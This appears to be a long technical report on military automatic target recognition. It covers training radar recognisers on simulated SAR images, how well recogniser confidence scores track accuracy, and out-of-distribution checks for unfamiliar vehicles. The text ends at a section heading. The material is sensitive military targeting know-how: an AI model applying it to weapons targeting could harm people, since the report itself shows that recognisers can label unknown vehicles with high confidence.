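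The developers of SHIFT, a large simulated driving dataset, compared it with real footage. When conditions changed, detection worsened in similar ways in both. But detectors did best under overcast skies in the real footage and in clear weather in the simulation, so even a generally faithful simulation can be wrong about which of two conditions is easier for detectors.

A detector trained and tested on images rendered by the same software can also score well by relying on artefacts that appear in both sets. Testers can reduce this risk by rendering the test images with different software and checking the most important results against a few real photographs. To check the effect of a cage, for example, they could photograph one of their own tanks with and without one.

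## Can simulated radar images replace measured ones?

Developers can often find a few real photographs of an enemy tank on the web, but radar images are much harder to get because someone has to fly a radar past the tank. Radar developers therefore have more reason to train on simulated images alone. Networks trained this way now label about 88% of the measured MSTAR test images correctly, up from 75% in 2022. The test images show only ten vehicle types, recorded by one radar whose properties the simulators copied.

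### From a computer model to a radar image

A radar simulator starts with a CAD model, a three-dimensional computer drawing with a surface made of small flat faces. The modeller assigns each face a material, which determines how strongly the face reflects radar waves. Solving the equations of electromagnetism exactly for a whole vehicle would take too long for thousands of images, so fast simulators treat the waves as rays that bounce from face to face.

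The French company Scalian has two simulators that do this in different ways. Salsa fires a dense grid of rays at the model and follows each one through several bounces. MOCEM, which Scalian develops for the French defence ministry, searches the model for shapes that produce strong echoes, such as flat plates and right-angled corners. It then calculates each echo with a ready-made formula.

Echoes that land in the same pixel add up as waves:

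pixel = Σ aᵢ × exp(−4πjRᵢ / λ)

Here aᵢ is the strength of echo i, Rᵢ the distance from the radar to the reflector, λ the wavelength and j the square root of −1. The image shows the size of the sum. MSTAR's wavelength is about 3 centimetres, so moving a hatch 7.5 millimetres closer to the radar reverses the sign of its echo. If that echo used to reinforce an equally strong one, the two now cancel and a bright point disappears.

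The simulator then blurs the image to the radar's resolution and adds noise. To save time, both simulators can calculate the echoes from a single point in the middle of the flight path. This ignores changes in which parts of the vehicle are visible as the aircraft passes.

### Where the simulation goes wrong

An army knows its own radar, so resolution and sensor noise are the easiest things to copy, but the vehicle is harder. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) compared CAD models from the internet with photographs of the MSTAR vehicles and found many errors. The model of the truck was 40 centimetres too long and had no front winch, and the bulldozer's blade was in the wrong position. The researchers had also given a wooden log on the anti-aircraft gun the properties of metal. On the BTR-60 troop carrier, a misplaced part at the rear formed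 a corner that produced echoes missing from the measured images.

Even an accurate model of a vehicle lacks the dents and dirt of a real one, and simulated ground is usually flat and empty. Simulators can also miss echoes that bounce between several parts of the vehicle. In the tests in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, the MOCEM simulator included only echoes with up to three bounces, while the Salsa simulator followed up to five.

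Fine detail may matter less to a network than the wave formula suggests. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, the Scalian team varied the spacing of the simulated rays and tested the resulting networks on MSTAR. Accuracy was 85% with one ray per square centimetre and 79.5% with one ray per 10-centimetre square, which misses many small parts. But the target models came from the internet and many of their small parts were probably wrong, so fine detail might help more with an accurate model.

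### Why high scores on SAMPLE mislead

SAMPLE, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, contains 1,345 pairs of radar images, 806 for training and 539 for testing. Each pair consists of a measured image from the MSTAR collection and a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle.

*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how the dataset's makers used photographs and notes from the original trial to set the simulated vehicles' doors, hatches and equipment as they had been that day. They matched the configuration so that researchers could study the other differences between simulated and measured images.

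Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the simulated images alone and tested them on the measured ones. A plain network identified 64% of the measured images correctly. The best combination of training methods raised accuracy to 91%, and averaging several networks raised it to almost 95%.

An army could not match an enemy vehicle so closely, because it doesn't know where the crew will point the turret or what they will bolt to the hull. SAMPLE also shifts each measured image until the vehicle lines up with its simulated counterpart. In the field, that would require knowing which vehicle it was before the recogniser had identified it. The images cover only 70° of the full circle and leave out views from directly in front, behind or the side.

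Camus and colleagues loosened the match by using the measured images without the shift and by adding measured images of other T-72s and BMP-2s. The CAD models still matched the real vehicles for the other eight vehicle types.

| Training method | Original SAMPLE test | Looser match | Looser match, with random shifts in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 63.8% | 33.6% | 38.5% |
| Softened labels, noise and dropout | 91.1% | 47.9% | 54.8% |
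| Adversarial training, noise and dropout | 89.5% | 47.0% | 66.1% |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. The last method had lost 42 points, and randomly shifting the training images recovered 19 of them. Much of the loss therefore came from vehicles no longer being lined up.

SAMPLE was also a poor guide to which method to use. When Camus and colleagues trained on their own simulated images, with random shifts, and tested on MSTAR, the method that had scored 91.1% on SAMPLE scored 31.4%, below the plain network's 43.1%.

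### Training without a matched vehicle

For that test, Camus and colleagues used MOCEM and one internet model per vehicle type. They simulated each vehicle every half degree around the circle at depression angles of 16°, 17° and 18°, which gave 21,600 images. They tested on measured images taken at 15°, including the extra T-72s and BMP-2s. Accuracy rose as they added each technique:

| Training on MOCEM images | Accuracy on MSTAR |
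|---|---|
| Plain network | 23.5% |
| + random shifts | 43.1% |
| + random resolution, noise and ground brightness | 50.5% |
| + adversarial training | 66.7% |
| + larger network | 73.4% |
| + averaging over ten networks and shifted copies of each test image | 75.3% |

The first two rows use a simulated ground about as bright as MSTAR's. With much darker ground, the network with random shifts scored only 25.5%. An army would not know the right brightness in advance, and domain randomisation, here applied to brightness, removes the need to guess. The team also deleted some of the vehicle's brightest points at random so that the network could not depend on any one of them.

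Adversarial training changes each training image slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to give the right label anyway. If x is the image and g is the gradient of the error with respect to its pixels, the altered image is

x′ = x + εg / ‖g‖

where ε sets the size of the change. A likely reason it helps is that a simulated vehicle has faint features peculiar to its CAD model, which a network can learn as a shortcut. Small changes can easily hide or reverse faint features, so the network has to rely on stronger ones, which are more likely to exist on the real vehicle.

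*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Delhommé and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of almost 71% with MOCEM, achieved by varying the properties of individual reflectors during training. That is below the 2022 MOCEM result, but the two groups used different learning methods, so the scores do not show which way of varying the images is better.

Camus and colleagues also argue that simulation can compete with measured images when the vehicles differ from those in training. They trained an older type of network on measured images of one T-72, and it identified other T-72s 71.6% of the time. Their simulation-trained networks scored 77.2% on T-72s. But the simulation-trained system used a larger network, adversarial training and averaging, and the system trained on measured images used none of these. Wang and colleagues' best network, also trained on measured images,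 scored 97.2% on unfamiliar T-72s and BMP-2s.

### Two simulators and rougher ground

*Combining SAR Simulators* tested how much the choice of simulator matters. The Scalian team gave MOCEM and Salsa the same CAD models and materials, then trained the same kind of network on the resulting images. Networks trained on MOCEM's images scored 80.6% on MSTAR, compared with 86.4% for Salsa's and 87.9% for both sets together. The team attributes MOCEM's improvement since 2022 to calculating images on a finer grid, which places reflectors more accurately when they fall between pixels.

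Combining the simulators probably helped because they make different mistakes. A false bright point that appears only in MOCEM's images becomes a less reliable cue when half the images come from Salsa. But the gain was only 1.6 points, or about 50 of the 3,203 test images. Chance may explain part of it, since accuracy in 2022 had varied by almost 2 points depending only on which ten trained networks the team averaged.

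Salsa's lead over MOCEM may have more to do with the ground than with the vehicle. Some of the radar pulse bounces between the hull and the ground before it returns, an effect called electromagnetic coupling. In the 2026 Salsa study, the team kept the vehicles the same and changed only the ground beneath them:

| Simulated ground in training | Accuracy on MSTAR |
|---|---|
| No echoes between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
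| Flat | 79.4% |
| One of nine rough surfaces | 82.3% to 86.4% |
| All nine rough surfaces mixed | 86.5% |

Flat ground acts like a mirror and produces strong echoes in a few exact directions, while rough ground scatters them. A network trained on images simulated with flat ground can therefore learn to expect bright points that rarely appear in real images. With flat ground, Salsa did no better than MOCEM had in the earlier study, although the two studies used slightly different settings.

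Mixing the surfaces did no better than using the best single surface, but the team could identify that surface only by testing on measured images. A developer without such images might have chosen the surface that gave 82.3%. In a further test on simulated images, networks trained on one surface lost 3.7 points on average when the surface changed.

Changing the simulated soil from dry to wet made little difference. This doesn't show that recognisers can ignore rain, because the measured test images were the same each time and the training already varied the brightness of the ground.

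A simulator's speed may prove as useful as its accuracy. MOCEM took two weeks on two ordinary computers to produce the 2022 images, while Salsa produced the same number in about seven minutes on one graphics card. Training a network then takes a few hours. If a new kind of cage appears on enemy tanks, a developer with a rough CAD model of it could retrain the recogniser within a day.

### Adding a few measured images

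Simulation helps more when developers also have some measured images, as it did with photographs. Raeker, Hill and colleagues tested this on five vehicle types in *Improving SAR ATR Using Synthetic Data via Transfer Learning*. A network trained only on SAMPLE's simulated images scored 64.4% on MSTAR, and one trained only on about 45 measured images scored 77.2%. Training on the simulated images and then on the measured ones gave 90.6%.

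The measured training and test images came from the same trial, so their shared background could have helped the classifier. But Raeker and colleagues kept only the 500 brightest pixels of each image, which should have removed most of the background grass.

Simulated images have to show the vehicle types that the system must recognize. When Raeker and colleagues simulated five vehicle types and then trained and tested on five others, the simulated images helped only slightly. Researchers have also trained networks to make simulated images look measured, reaching almost 95% accuracy. Camus and colleagues report that this does not work for vehicle types missing from the measured data, which are the types an army most needs to simulate.

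### Do these scores show readiness for combat?

MSTAR's background leak is less of a problem for a network trained only on simulated images than in ordinary MSTAR tests. Shaya's networks could classify chips that didn't contain the vehicle because they had trained on measured chips with matching backgrounds. Simulated training images with random clutter don't include those backgrounds. They also don't include the individual vehicles in the test, most of which do appear in the measured MSTAR training images. Comparing the simulation-trained network's 88% with the usual 99% therefore makes simulation look worse than it is.

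A bigger concern is that the Scalian team has tested on the same measured images, from MSTAR, since 2022. It chose the form of adversarial training and the ray spacing by comparing results, and it describes no separate set of measured images for these choices. Some settings may therefore suit MSTAR better than other collections. However, the team reports a blind trial on different vehicles and a different radar, in which the people who made the simulations and trained the networks never saw the test images. It says the results were similar but gives no figures.

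The test is also much easier than recognizing targets in war. The training angles were within 3° of the test angle, and every image contained one of the ten known vehicles. The images date from the 1990s, so none of the tanks has an anti-drone cage. The Salsa study leaves turning turrets, removable fuel tanks and nearby trees for future work.

Researchers have begun to fill some of these gaps. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) reports almost 90% accuracy for detectors trained on MOCEM images and tested on measured vehicles pasted into other measured backgrounds. But this test, like the pasting test by Peng and colleagues, leaves out the coupling between each vehicle and its new ground. In *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio added the rest of the public MSTAR images to SAMPLE so researchers can test recognisers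 on vehicles missing from their library.

A fair test would use measured images from several sites and radars, withheld from the developers until training was finished. The images would show vehicles with turned turrets, added armour and damage, as well as unknown vehicles and empty ground. The testers would also use the same methods to train a second network on measured images of other vehicles of the same types, to show how much accuracy is lost by training on simulated images instead.

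A developer could run part of this test now with the ATRNet-STAR images of Liu and colleagues, although the vehicles are civilian. Shaya's networks, trained on measured images, scored at most 30.8% in the dataset's three unfamiliar kinds of scene. The developer could simulate the same cars and trucks from CAD models on many kinds of ground, with walls and trees nearby. If a network trained only on the simulated images scored above 30.8% in the same three kinds of scene, that would be better evidence for simulation than a gain of a few points on MSTAR.

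## Does the confidence score fall when the recogniser is wrong?

Training on simulated images reduces a recogniser's mistakes but does not eliminate them. The remaining mistakes would matter less if the confidence score dropped whenever the label was wrong, because the system could then pass those images to a person or hold fire. In the Air Force trial Simpson described, the recogniser's confidence was about 90% on data where only about 25% of its answers were right.

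### A comparison among known classes

The confidence score normally comes from softmax, which gave the combine harvester the same 86% as a clear T-72. Softmax finds the best match among the available labels without testing whether that match is good enough, as Chen, Xiao and Fang explain in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026).

Even a strict confidence threshold may not reject an unknown vehicle. Suppose a recogniser has three classes, and a clear image of a T-72 scores 8 for "T-72", 2 for "BMP-2" and 1 for "truck", which gives a confidence of 99.7%. An unknown tank that scores 5, 1 and 0 in the same order still gets about 98%, so a threshold of 95% would accept both vehicles.

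Softmax confidence can fall when known classes look alike. If a T-62 and a T-72 are often indistinguishable in distant training images, training penalises confident answers on those images and pushes the probabilities towards an even split. But according to *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), a softmax layer by itself does not learn to lower its confidence on inputs far from the training data.

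### Far from the training data

In many networks, confidence rises towards 100% as inputs move far away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the pixel values. Take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α. Because there are only finitely many regions, αx eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the score for class k is

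s(k) = α × m(k) + c(k)

where m(k) and c(k) are constants. The class with the largest m(k) pulls steadily ahead. If its lead over a single rival equals α, the confidence is 73% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 5.

The proof covers almost every direction in which an input can move away, provided that no two classes' scores depend on the pixels in exactly the same way in the outer regions. It also requires that input values have no upper limit. Pixel values do have one, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. It does not cover ConvNeXt, the network in Shaya's radar experiments, either, because ConvNeXt uses a smoother function than ReLU and rescales its features.

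"Far away" here means that an input's pixel values are far outside the range of the training data. A T-72 under a metal shell has pixel values in the same range as a bare one, so the theorem does not predict its score. The theorem does show that a network has no built-in tendency to become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Some other classifiers do, such as radial basis function networks, which compare an input with stored training examples. Hein and colleagues prove that these networks give all classes nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from every stored example.

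### Calibration

A recogniser is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the labels it gives at 0.8 are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a tester sorts the labels into bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of labels:

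ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of labels in bin b and N is the total. An invented recogniser might give these results for 100 vehicles on a winter front:

| Average confidence | Labels | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 36 | 60% | 0.35 | 0.210 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.15 | 0.015 |

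The ECE is 0.30. Because the recogniser is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals the difference between its average confidence (85%) and its overall accuracy (55%). An ECE can never be smaller than that difference, so if the Air Force figures are averages over the same answers, the Air Force recogniser's ECE was at least 0.65.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. If the recogniser in the table gave every label a confidence of 0.55, its ECE would be zero, but the score would not help anyone find the 45 mistakes.

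The result also depends on what the tester counts as a correct detection. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) examines this problem in thermal drone images of people. Suppose a person covers 6 by 12 pixels, and the detector draws a box of the right size that is 2 pixels off in each direction. The overlap, measured as intersection over union, is 38%, so the usual 50% rule counts the box as wrong, although it is plainly on the person. Training meant to improve calibration then lowers the detector's confidence in such boxes, and the detector becomes underconfident about people it has found.

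### Ranking mistakes and setting a threshold

A confidence score can tend to rank right answers above wrong ones even when its value is misleading. The usual measure of this ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect ranking.

Suppose that after a distribution shift every correct label scores at least 0.97 and every wrong one scores between 0.92 and 0.96. The scores rank every correct label above every wrong one, but a threshold of 0.9, chosen in peacetime, accepts every mistake. A threshold of 0.965 would reject them all, but finding it takes labelled images from the new conditions. An operator who has to set the threshold before a mission therefore needs a given score to mean the same chance of being correct after the shift as before it.

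### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct overconfidence after training. It divides all class scores by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

p(k) = e^(s(k)/T) / [ e^(s(1)/T) + e^(s(2)/T) + … ]

The developer chooses the T that makes the probabilities best fit the true labels of images kept out of training. A T above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the predicted label. With T = 3, the confidence drops from 99.7% to 81% for the T-72 above and from 98% to 69% for the unknown tank.

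Temperature scaling depends only on the class scores. The corrected confidence of 81% was accurate in peacetime if 81% of labels with the T-72's scores were right. Snow might reduce that accuracy to 40%, but temperature scaling would still give 81%. A more flexible correction has the same weakness if it also converts each score into a fixed probability. A higher temperature doesn't prevent the effect that Hein and colleagues described either, because the gaps between scores keep growing, and dividing them by the temperature only delays the rise in confidence.

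The correction can also make the scores worse. If a network is underconfident on peacetime images, the best T is below 1, which raises its confidence and can make it overconfident after a shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), a study of newer networks and foundation models, reports that corrections applied after training become less effective under severe shift and sometimes leave the scores worse.

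In the classic test, from 2019, Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of image damage, such as blur, at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE under mild damage, but the error rose sharply as the damage increased. Temperature scaling was still better than no correction on these images, but on data about clicks on online advertisements, it made the predicted probabilities worse under shift.

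A shift that hardly troubles people can make a network's confidence scores much less reliable. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) describes networks calibrated on two collections of digits, one handwritten on post and one from house numbers. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.015 on familiar collections and 0.162 on a third, handwritten collection.

### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

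An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks that start training from different random values. On familiar images, the networks mostly agree. On unfamiliar ones they may disagree, which lowers the average. Suppose three networks give "tank" 95% and "truck" 5%, while two give the reverse. The ensemble's confidence in "tank" is (3 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05) / 5, or 59%.

Ensembles did best overall in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, although they too got worse as the shift increased. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the ordinary one under medium or strong damage, so size alone does not explain the benefit.

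The method relies on the five networks disagreeing when they are wrong. If all five have learned the same shortcut, they will make the same mistake with high confidence. This is a real possibility with MSTAR, because every network trains on the same vehicles on the same patches of grass.

Bayesian methods can be used for a similar purpose. They consider many plausible sets of weights for one network, but the exact calculation is impractical for large networks, so developers approximate it. The most common approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, runs an image through the network several times with different random parts switched off, then averages the results. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) uses ten such runs on radar images of ships and applies dropout only to the final classifier, which saves computing time. However, Ovadia and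 colleagues found that dropout restricted to the last layer did worse than an ordinary network on damaged photographs. Another approximation, variational inference, did best on handwritten digits but was difficult to get working on larger problems.

### Satellite and aerial images

*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) recounts that in 2017 researchers found neural networks to be poorly calibrated, but by 2021 others were arguing that newer networks were well calibrated. Recent tests on overhead images suggest that good calibration on clean images is still a weak guide to calibration when images differ from the training data.

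In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, which turn pictures into features, on four collections of satellite and aerial images. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of each one to name the type of scene. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images.

| Test images | Average accuracy | ECE |
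|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | About 0.04 on average |
| Medium cloud | 34% | Above 0.2 for 15 of 16 encoders |
| Heaviest cloud | 15% | 0.32 to 0.82 |
| Medium sensor noise | 15% | Above 0.6 for 7 of 16 encoders |
| Medium motion blur | 66% | Below 0.2 for 13 of 16 encoders |

The heaviest cloud covers the whole image, so low accuracy there is probably unavoidable. Confidence should still have fallen with accuracy, but almost every encoder became more overconfident as the damage to the image increased. The encoders that were best calibrated on clean images were not reliably the best calibrated under cloud, as the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

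Encoders pre-trained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident than those pre-trained on everyday photographs. On two collections where all the encoders received the same colour images, their average ECE under medium cloud was 0.44, compared with 0.25 for the others. Lehmann and colleagues hypothesise, based on correlations, that the specialised encoders had learned features that barely change when an image is degraded, so their confidence barely changes either. If this is right, training a radar network to ignore clutter could have the same side effect.

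Neither temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images nor an ensemble could counteract the damage. The ensemble test was weak, though, because all five members used the same unchanged encoder and differed only in the simple classifier on top, so their predictions could not differ much. Ovadia and colleagues, by contrast, had trained whole networks separately.

A Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that considers many possible functions instead of one, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. A force that expects bad weather may accept the increase on clean images, where the ECE started at 0.04. But under severe cloud the ECE started between 0.32 and 0.82, and half of that is still too large for an operator to trust the confidence score.

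Sending the least confident answers to an analyst cannot make up for a recogniser that is wrong most of the time. If 15% of its answers are right, removing the least confident tenth raises the accuracy of the rest to at most 17%. Even if every wrong answer scored lower than every right one, an analyst would have to take over 83% of the images before 90% of the remaining answers were right.

### Object detectors

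Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained detectors on clear daytime street scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Darkness caused the largest losses:

| Detector | mAP50, clear day | mAP50, night | ECE, clear day | ECE, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 31.7 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 27.8 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
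| DETR | 28.0 | 10.4 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

YOLO11m lost more than half of its detection performance, but its confidence scores still appear almost perfectly trustworthy. One reason is that ECE covers only the boxes a detector draws. YOLO11m found 57% of buses by day and 17% at night, and a missed bus has no box and therefore no score.

Many low-confidence boxes can also hide overconfidence in the high-confidence ones. Suppose a detector draws 9,900 boxes at 1% confidence, of which 1% are right, and 100 boxes at 90% confidence, of which half are right. The second group is badly overconfident, but the ECE is only 0.004. A military tester should therefore calculate calibration separately for boxes above the operating threshold and for each class. At night, for example, only 13% of the boxes that YOLO11m labelled "truck" were right, but the test images contained just 22 trucks, so this class would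 hardly affect the overall figure.

The results for the other two detectors also need careful interpretation, because most of their calibration error was already present on clear days and DETR's low daytime score suggests that its training went badly.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies that evaluated detectors at the confidence thresholds they would use in practice. In one, most mistakes after the data shifted were missed objects. The other used isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from score to accuracy, to correct the confidence scores. This made the scores match accuracy more closely on artificially foggy street scenes, but the fog still made the bounding boxes less accurate. Both studies set their thresholds on images like those in training, so those thresholds can't guarantee a miss rate in new conditions.

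Retraining can also make an overconfident detector worse. Some methods adapt a detector to new conditions by treating its own high-confidence detections as correct labels. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) warns that this reinforces false detections when calibration fails. A unit that retrained its software this way on unchecked drone footage could train it to label burnt-out wrecks as intact tanks.

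### Models that state their confidence

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can also state how confident they are. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested a smaller and a larger model before and after calibration training. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.43 to 0.12 for the smaller model and from 0.40 to 0.08 for the larger one. But the stated confidence remained only weakly tied to the reasoning behind the answer, and most weakly to the model's description of the image. A model could therefore become well calibrated on average by learning how often it is right, without its confidence dropping when it misreads a particular image.

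*VL-Calibration* (2026), which introduced that training method, also found that confident mistakes came mainly from misread images. In a manual review of 1,000 answers, the most common cause was that the model had described something that was not there or misperceived something that was. The paper counted any confidence above 0.40 as high, so the finding covers many answers that an operator would not call confident.

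### Confidence on military vehicles

Radar specialists regard the problem as unsolved. Zhou and colleagues list the mismatch between confidence and accuracy among the tasks for future research.

Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a network on five of the ten MSTAR vehicle types and tested it on all ten. When the training set contained the howitzer, the BMP-2 and three other wheeled or tracked types, confidence separated known vehicles from unknown ones fairly well. When they trained on the other five types (the T-62, the T-72, the truck, the bulldozer and the anti-aircraft gun), it separated them much less well.

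The ranking was worse in the second test, and a developer who ran only the first would have had no warning of this. Choosing a different threshold would not have solved the problem, because the best threshold hardly moved between the two tests. Lee and Kim also used the labels of the test images to find each threshold, and an army would not have those labels for unknown vehicles.

Chen and colleagues found that confidence scores were even worse at separating known from unknown variants in photographs of aircraft. They trained a classifier on 50 variants and tested it on those and 50 others. An image of a known variant received a higher score than an image of an unknown one only 65% of the time. Their threshold rejected 48% of images of known variants and still accepted 31% of images of unknown ones.

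Better features did not stop the system from accepting unknown aircraft with high confidence. Replacing an older network, ResNet-50, with the stronger DINOv2 raised the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly from 10% to 50%. But among unknown aircraft to which the system gave a confidence of at least 0.9, the share it accepted also rose, from 48% to 87%. Part of that rise may be due to where each network's threshold happened to lie.

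Shaya's partial-library experiment would be well suited to measuring confidence on military-style radar mistakes, because it already produces many wrong labels under a known change of angle. His code is public, so another researcher could rerun the networks and record the confidence score for each label. They could then compare the share of wrong labels that score above 0.9 at the new angle with the share at the training angle.

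## Can a separate check spot unfamiliar inputs?

A softmax score shows which of the known classes fits an image best, but not whether any of them fits well. Software called an out-of-distribution detector checks this separately by giving each image a familiarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the system releases the recogniser's label. Otherwise it withholds the label or passes the image to a person.

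### Five ways to measure familiarity

**Maximum softmax probability** simply reuses the confidence score:

S(x) = max p(k)

*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, divides the class scores by a temperature of 100 before applying softmax. Softmax is almost linear at that temperature, so the check in effect measures how far the best class score is above the average. This still can't separate the clear T-72 from the combine harvester in the earlier example, because the best score leads the others by 4 in both cases.

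**The energy score** keeps the overall level of the class scores, which softmax discards:

S(x) = log [ e^s(1) + e^s(2) + … + e^s(K) ]

The energy is this number with a minus sign. The T-72 scored 12 for its own class and 8 for each of the other nine, which gives 12.2. The harvester scored 2 for one class and −2 for each of the other nine, which gives 2.2, so this check can tell them apart. It fails if an unfamiliar image produces high class scores, which can happen far from the training data.

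**The Mahalanobis distance** uses the network's features instead of its class scores. The developer finds the average features μ(k) of each class and a matrix C that describes how features vary within classes. For an image with features f, the distance to class k is

d(k) = √[ (f − μ(k))ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μ(k)) ]

and the check flags the image if even the smallest distance is too large. C⁻¹ rescales the distance by the normal variation. If one feature typically varies by 2 units within a class and another by 0.5, and the two are unrelated, a difference of 2 units counts as a distance of 1 in the former and 4 in the latter.

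**Nearest-neighbour checks** compare an image with stored training images instead of class averages. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first scales each image's list of features to length 1. The software then measures the distance from each stored image to its kth-nearest neighbour among the others, and sets a threshold that 99% of these distances don't exceed. It flags a new image if the distance to its kth-nearest stored image is above the threshold.

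**Outlier exposure** changes the training. The developer adds images of other things and trains the network to spread its confidence evenly over the known classes when it sees them:

training error = error on labelled vehicles + λ × error on outliers, measured against an even split

Inkawhich set λ to 0.5 and took his outliers from about 100,000 radar chips, 90% of them showing ships.

How well a score works can depend more on the image features it uses than on its formula. *Open Horizons* (2025) compared the first four scores on the same known and unknown classes. With features from ResNet-50, an older network trained on photographs, the scores ranked known images above unknown ones 48% to 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. With features from a CLIP model, all four did so 84% to 88% of the time.

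### AUROC and the false positive rate

Those percentages are values of AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half.

The false positive rate at 95% acceptance, or FPR95, is closer than AUROC to what an operator would experience. The tester sets the threshold so that the check accepts 95% of familiar images, then measures the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. That share can be high even when the AUROC is good. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tested checks on photographs of nearly identical statues. One check scored each photograph by its similarity to the closest known statue. With the best of three networks, its AUROC was 92.6%, but a threshold that accepted 90% of known statues also accepted 21.6% of unknown ones. Scoring by the gap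 between the best-matching statue and the runner-up cut that to about 8%.

Suppose a recogniser makes 1,000 detections, of which 50 are unfamiliar, and the check accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones. It flags 30 of the 50 unfamiliar inputs and about 48 of the 950 familiar ones, so about 78 in all. The other 20 unfamiliar inputs get through with a military label attached. The same check gives very different results when unfamiliar inputs are rarer or more common:

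| Unfamiliar inputs per 1,000 | Flagged | Share of flags that are right | Unfamiliar inputs let through | Their share of accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53 | 6% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 78 | 39% | 20 | 2% |
| 500 | 325 | 92% | 200 | 30% |

On a road full of tractors and vans, nearly every object flagged as unfamiliar would be unfamiliar, but almost a third of the accepted labels would be for types of object missing from the recogniser's training data.

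### Near and far cases

Researchers divide unfamiliar inputs by how closely they resemble the known classes. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) calls unseen classes "near" if they are similar in meaning to the known ones and "far" if their content or style is very different. A new Russian tank is near for a system trained to recognise Soviet tanks, while any tank is far for a system trained to recognise ships.

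Unfamiliar inputs that resemble a known class are harder to spot because the network's features describe what the known classes look like. A new tank has tracks, a turret and a gun, so the network can compute features for it that are close to those of the T-72. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested one check on a network that sorted images into ten classes of everyday objects and animals. When set to accept 95% of images from those ten classes, the check also accepted 37% of images from a collection of similar classes, but it rejected every handwritten digit.

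The hardest recent test comes from Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They went through photographs that annotators had wrongly assigned to one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and kept 655 that clearly show something else. One is a Denison barb, a small striped fish, that had been labelled "electric ray". They then tried 21 checks on a strong network:

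| Unfamiliar photographs | Accepted at 95% acceptance of familiar ones |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a cleaned set of classes absent from ImageNet | 16.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Each row shows the best of the 21 checks on that set, but an army would have to choose one before it met the new vehicle. On the other hand, the last row is hard by design, because people had already mistaken its objects for known ones, so it is a fair comparison for a new tank that an analyst might take for a T-72.

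Rozumnyi and colleagues did somewhat better with models that match images to words. They gave these models a second list of names, for things outside the known classes, and measured what share of an image's total similarity was to the known names. The best result was about 51% when a language model wrote the second list, and it improved to 6% when the list contained the true names of the unfamiliar objects. A developer could therefore list every vehicle the enemy might field, including those with no training images. This works only for vehicles that somebody can name and that the model has learned to match to images. It is also less promising for radar. In early tests, Shaya found that features from two such models did much worse on MSTAR than networks trained for the task.

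*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that some checks miss even very strange inputs, which people often assume are the easiest to detect.

### Held-out vehicles in radar images

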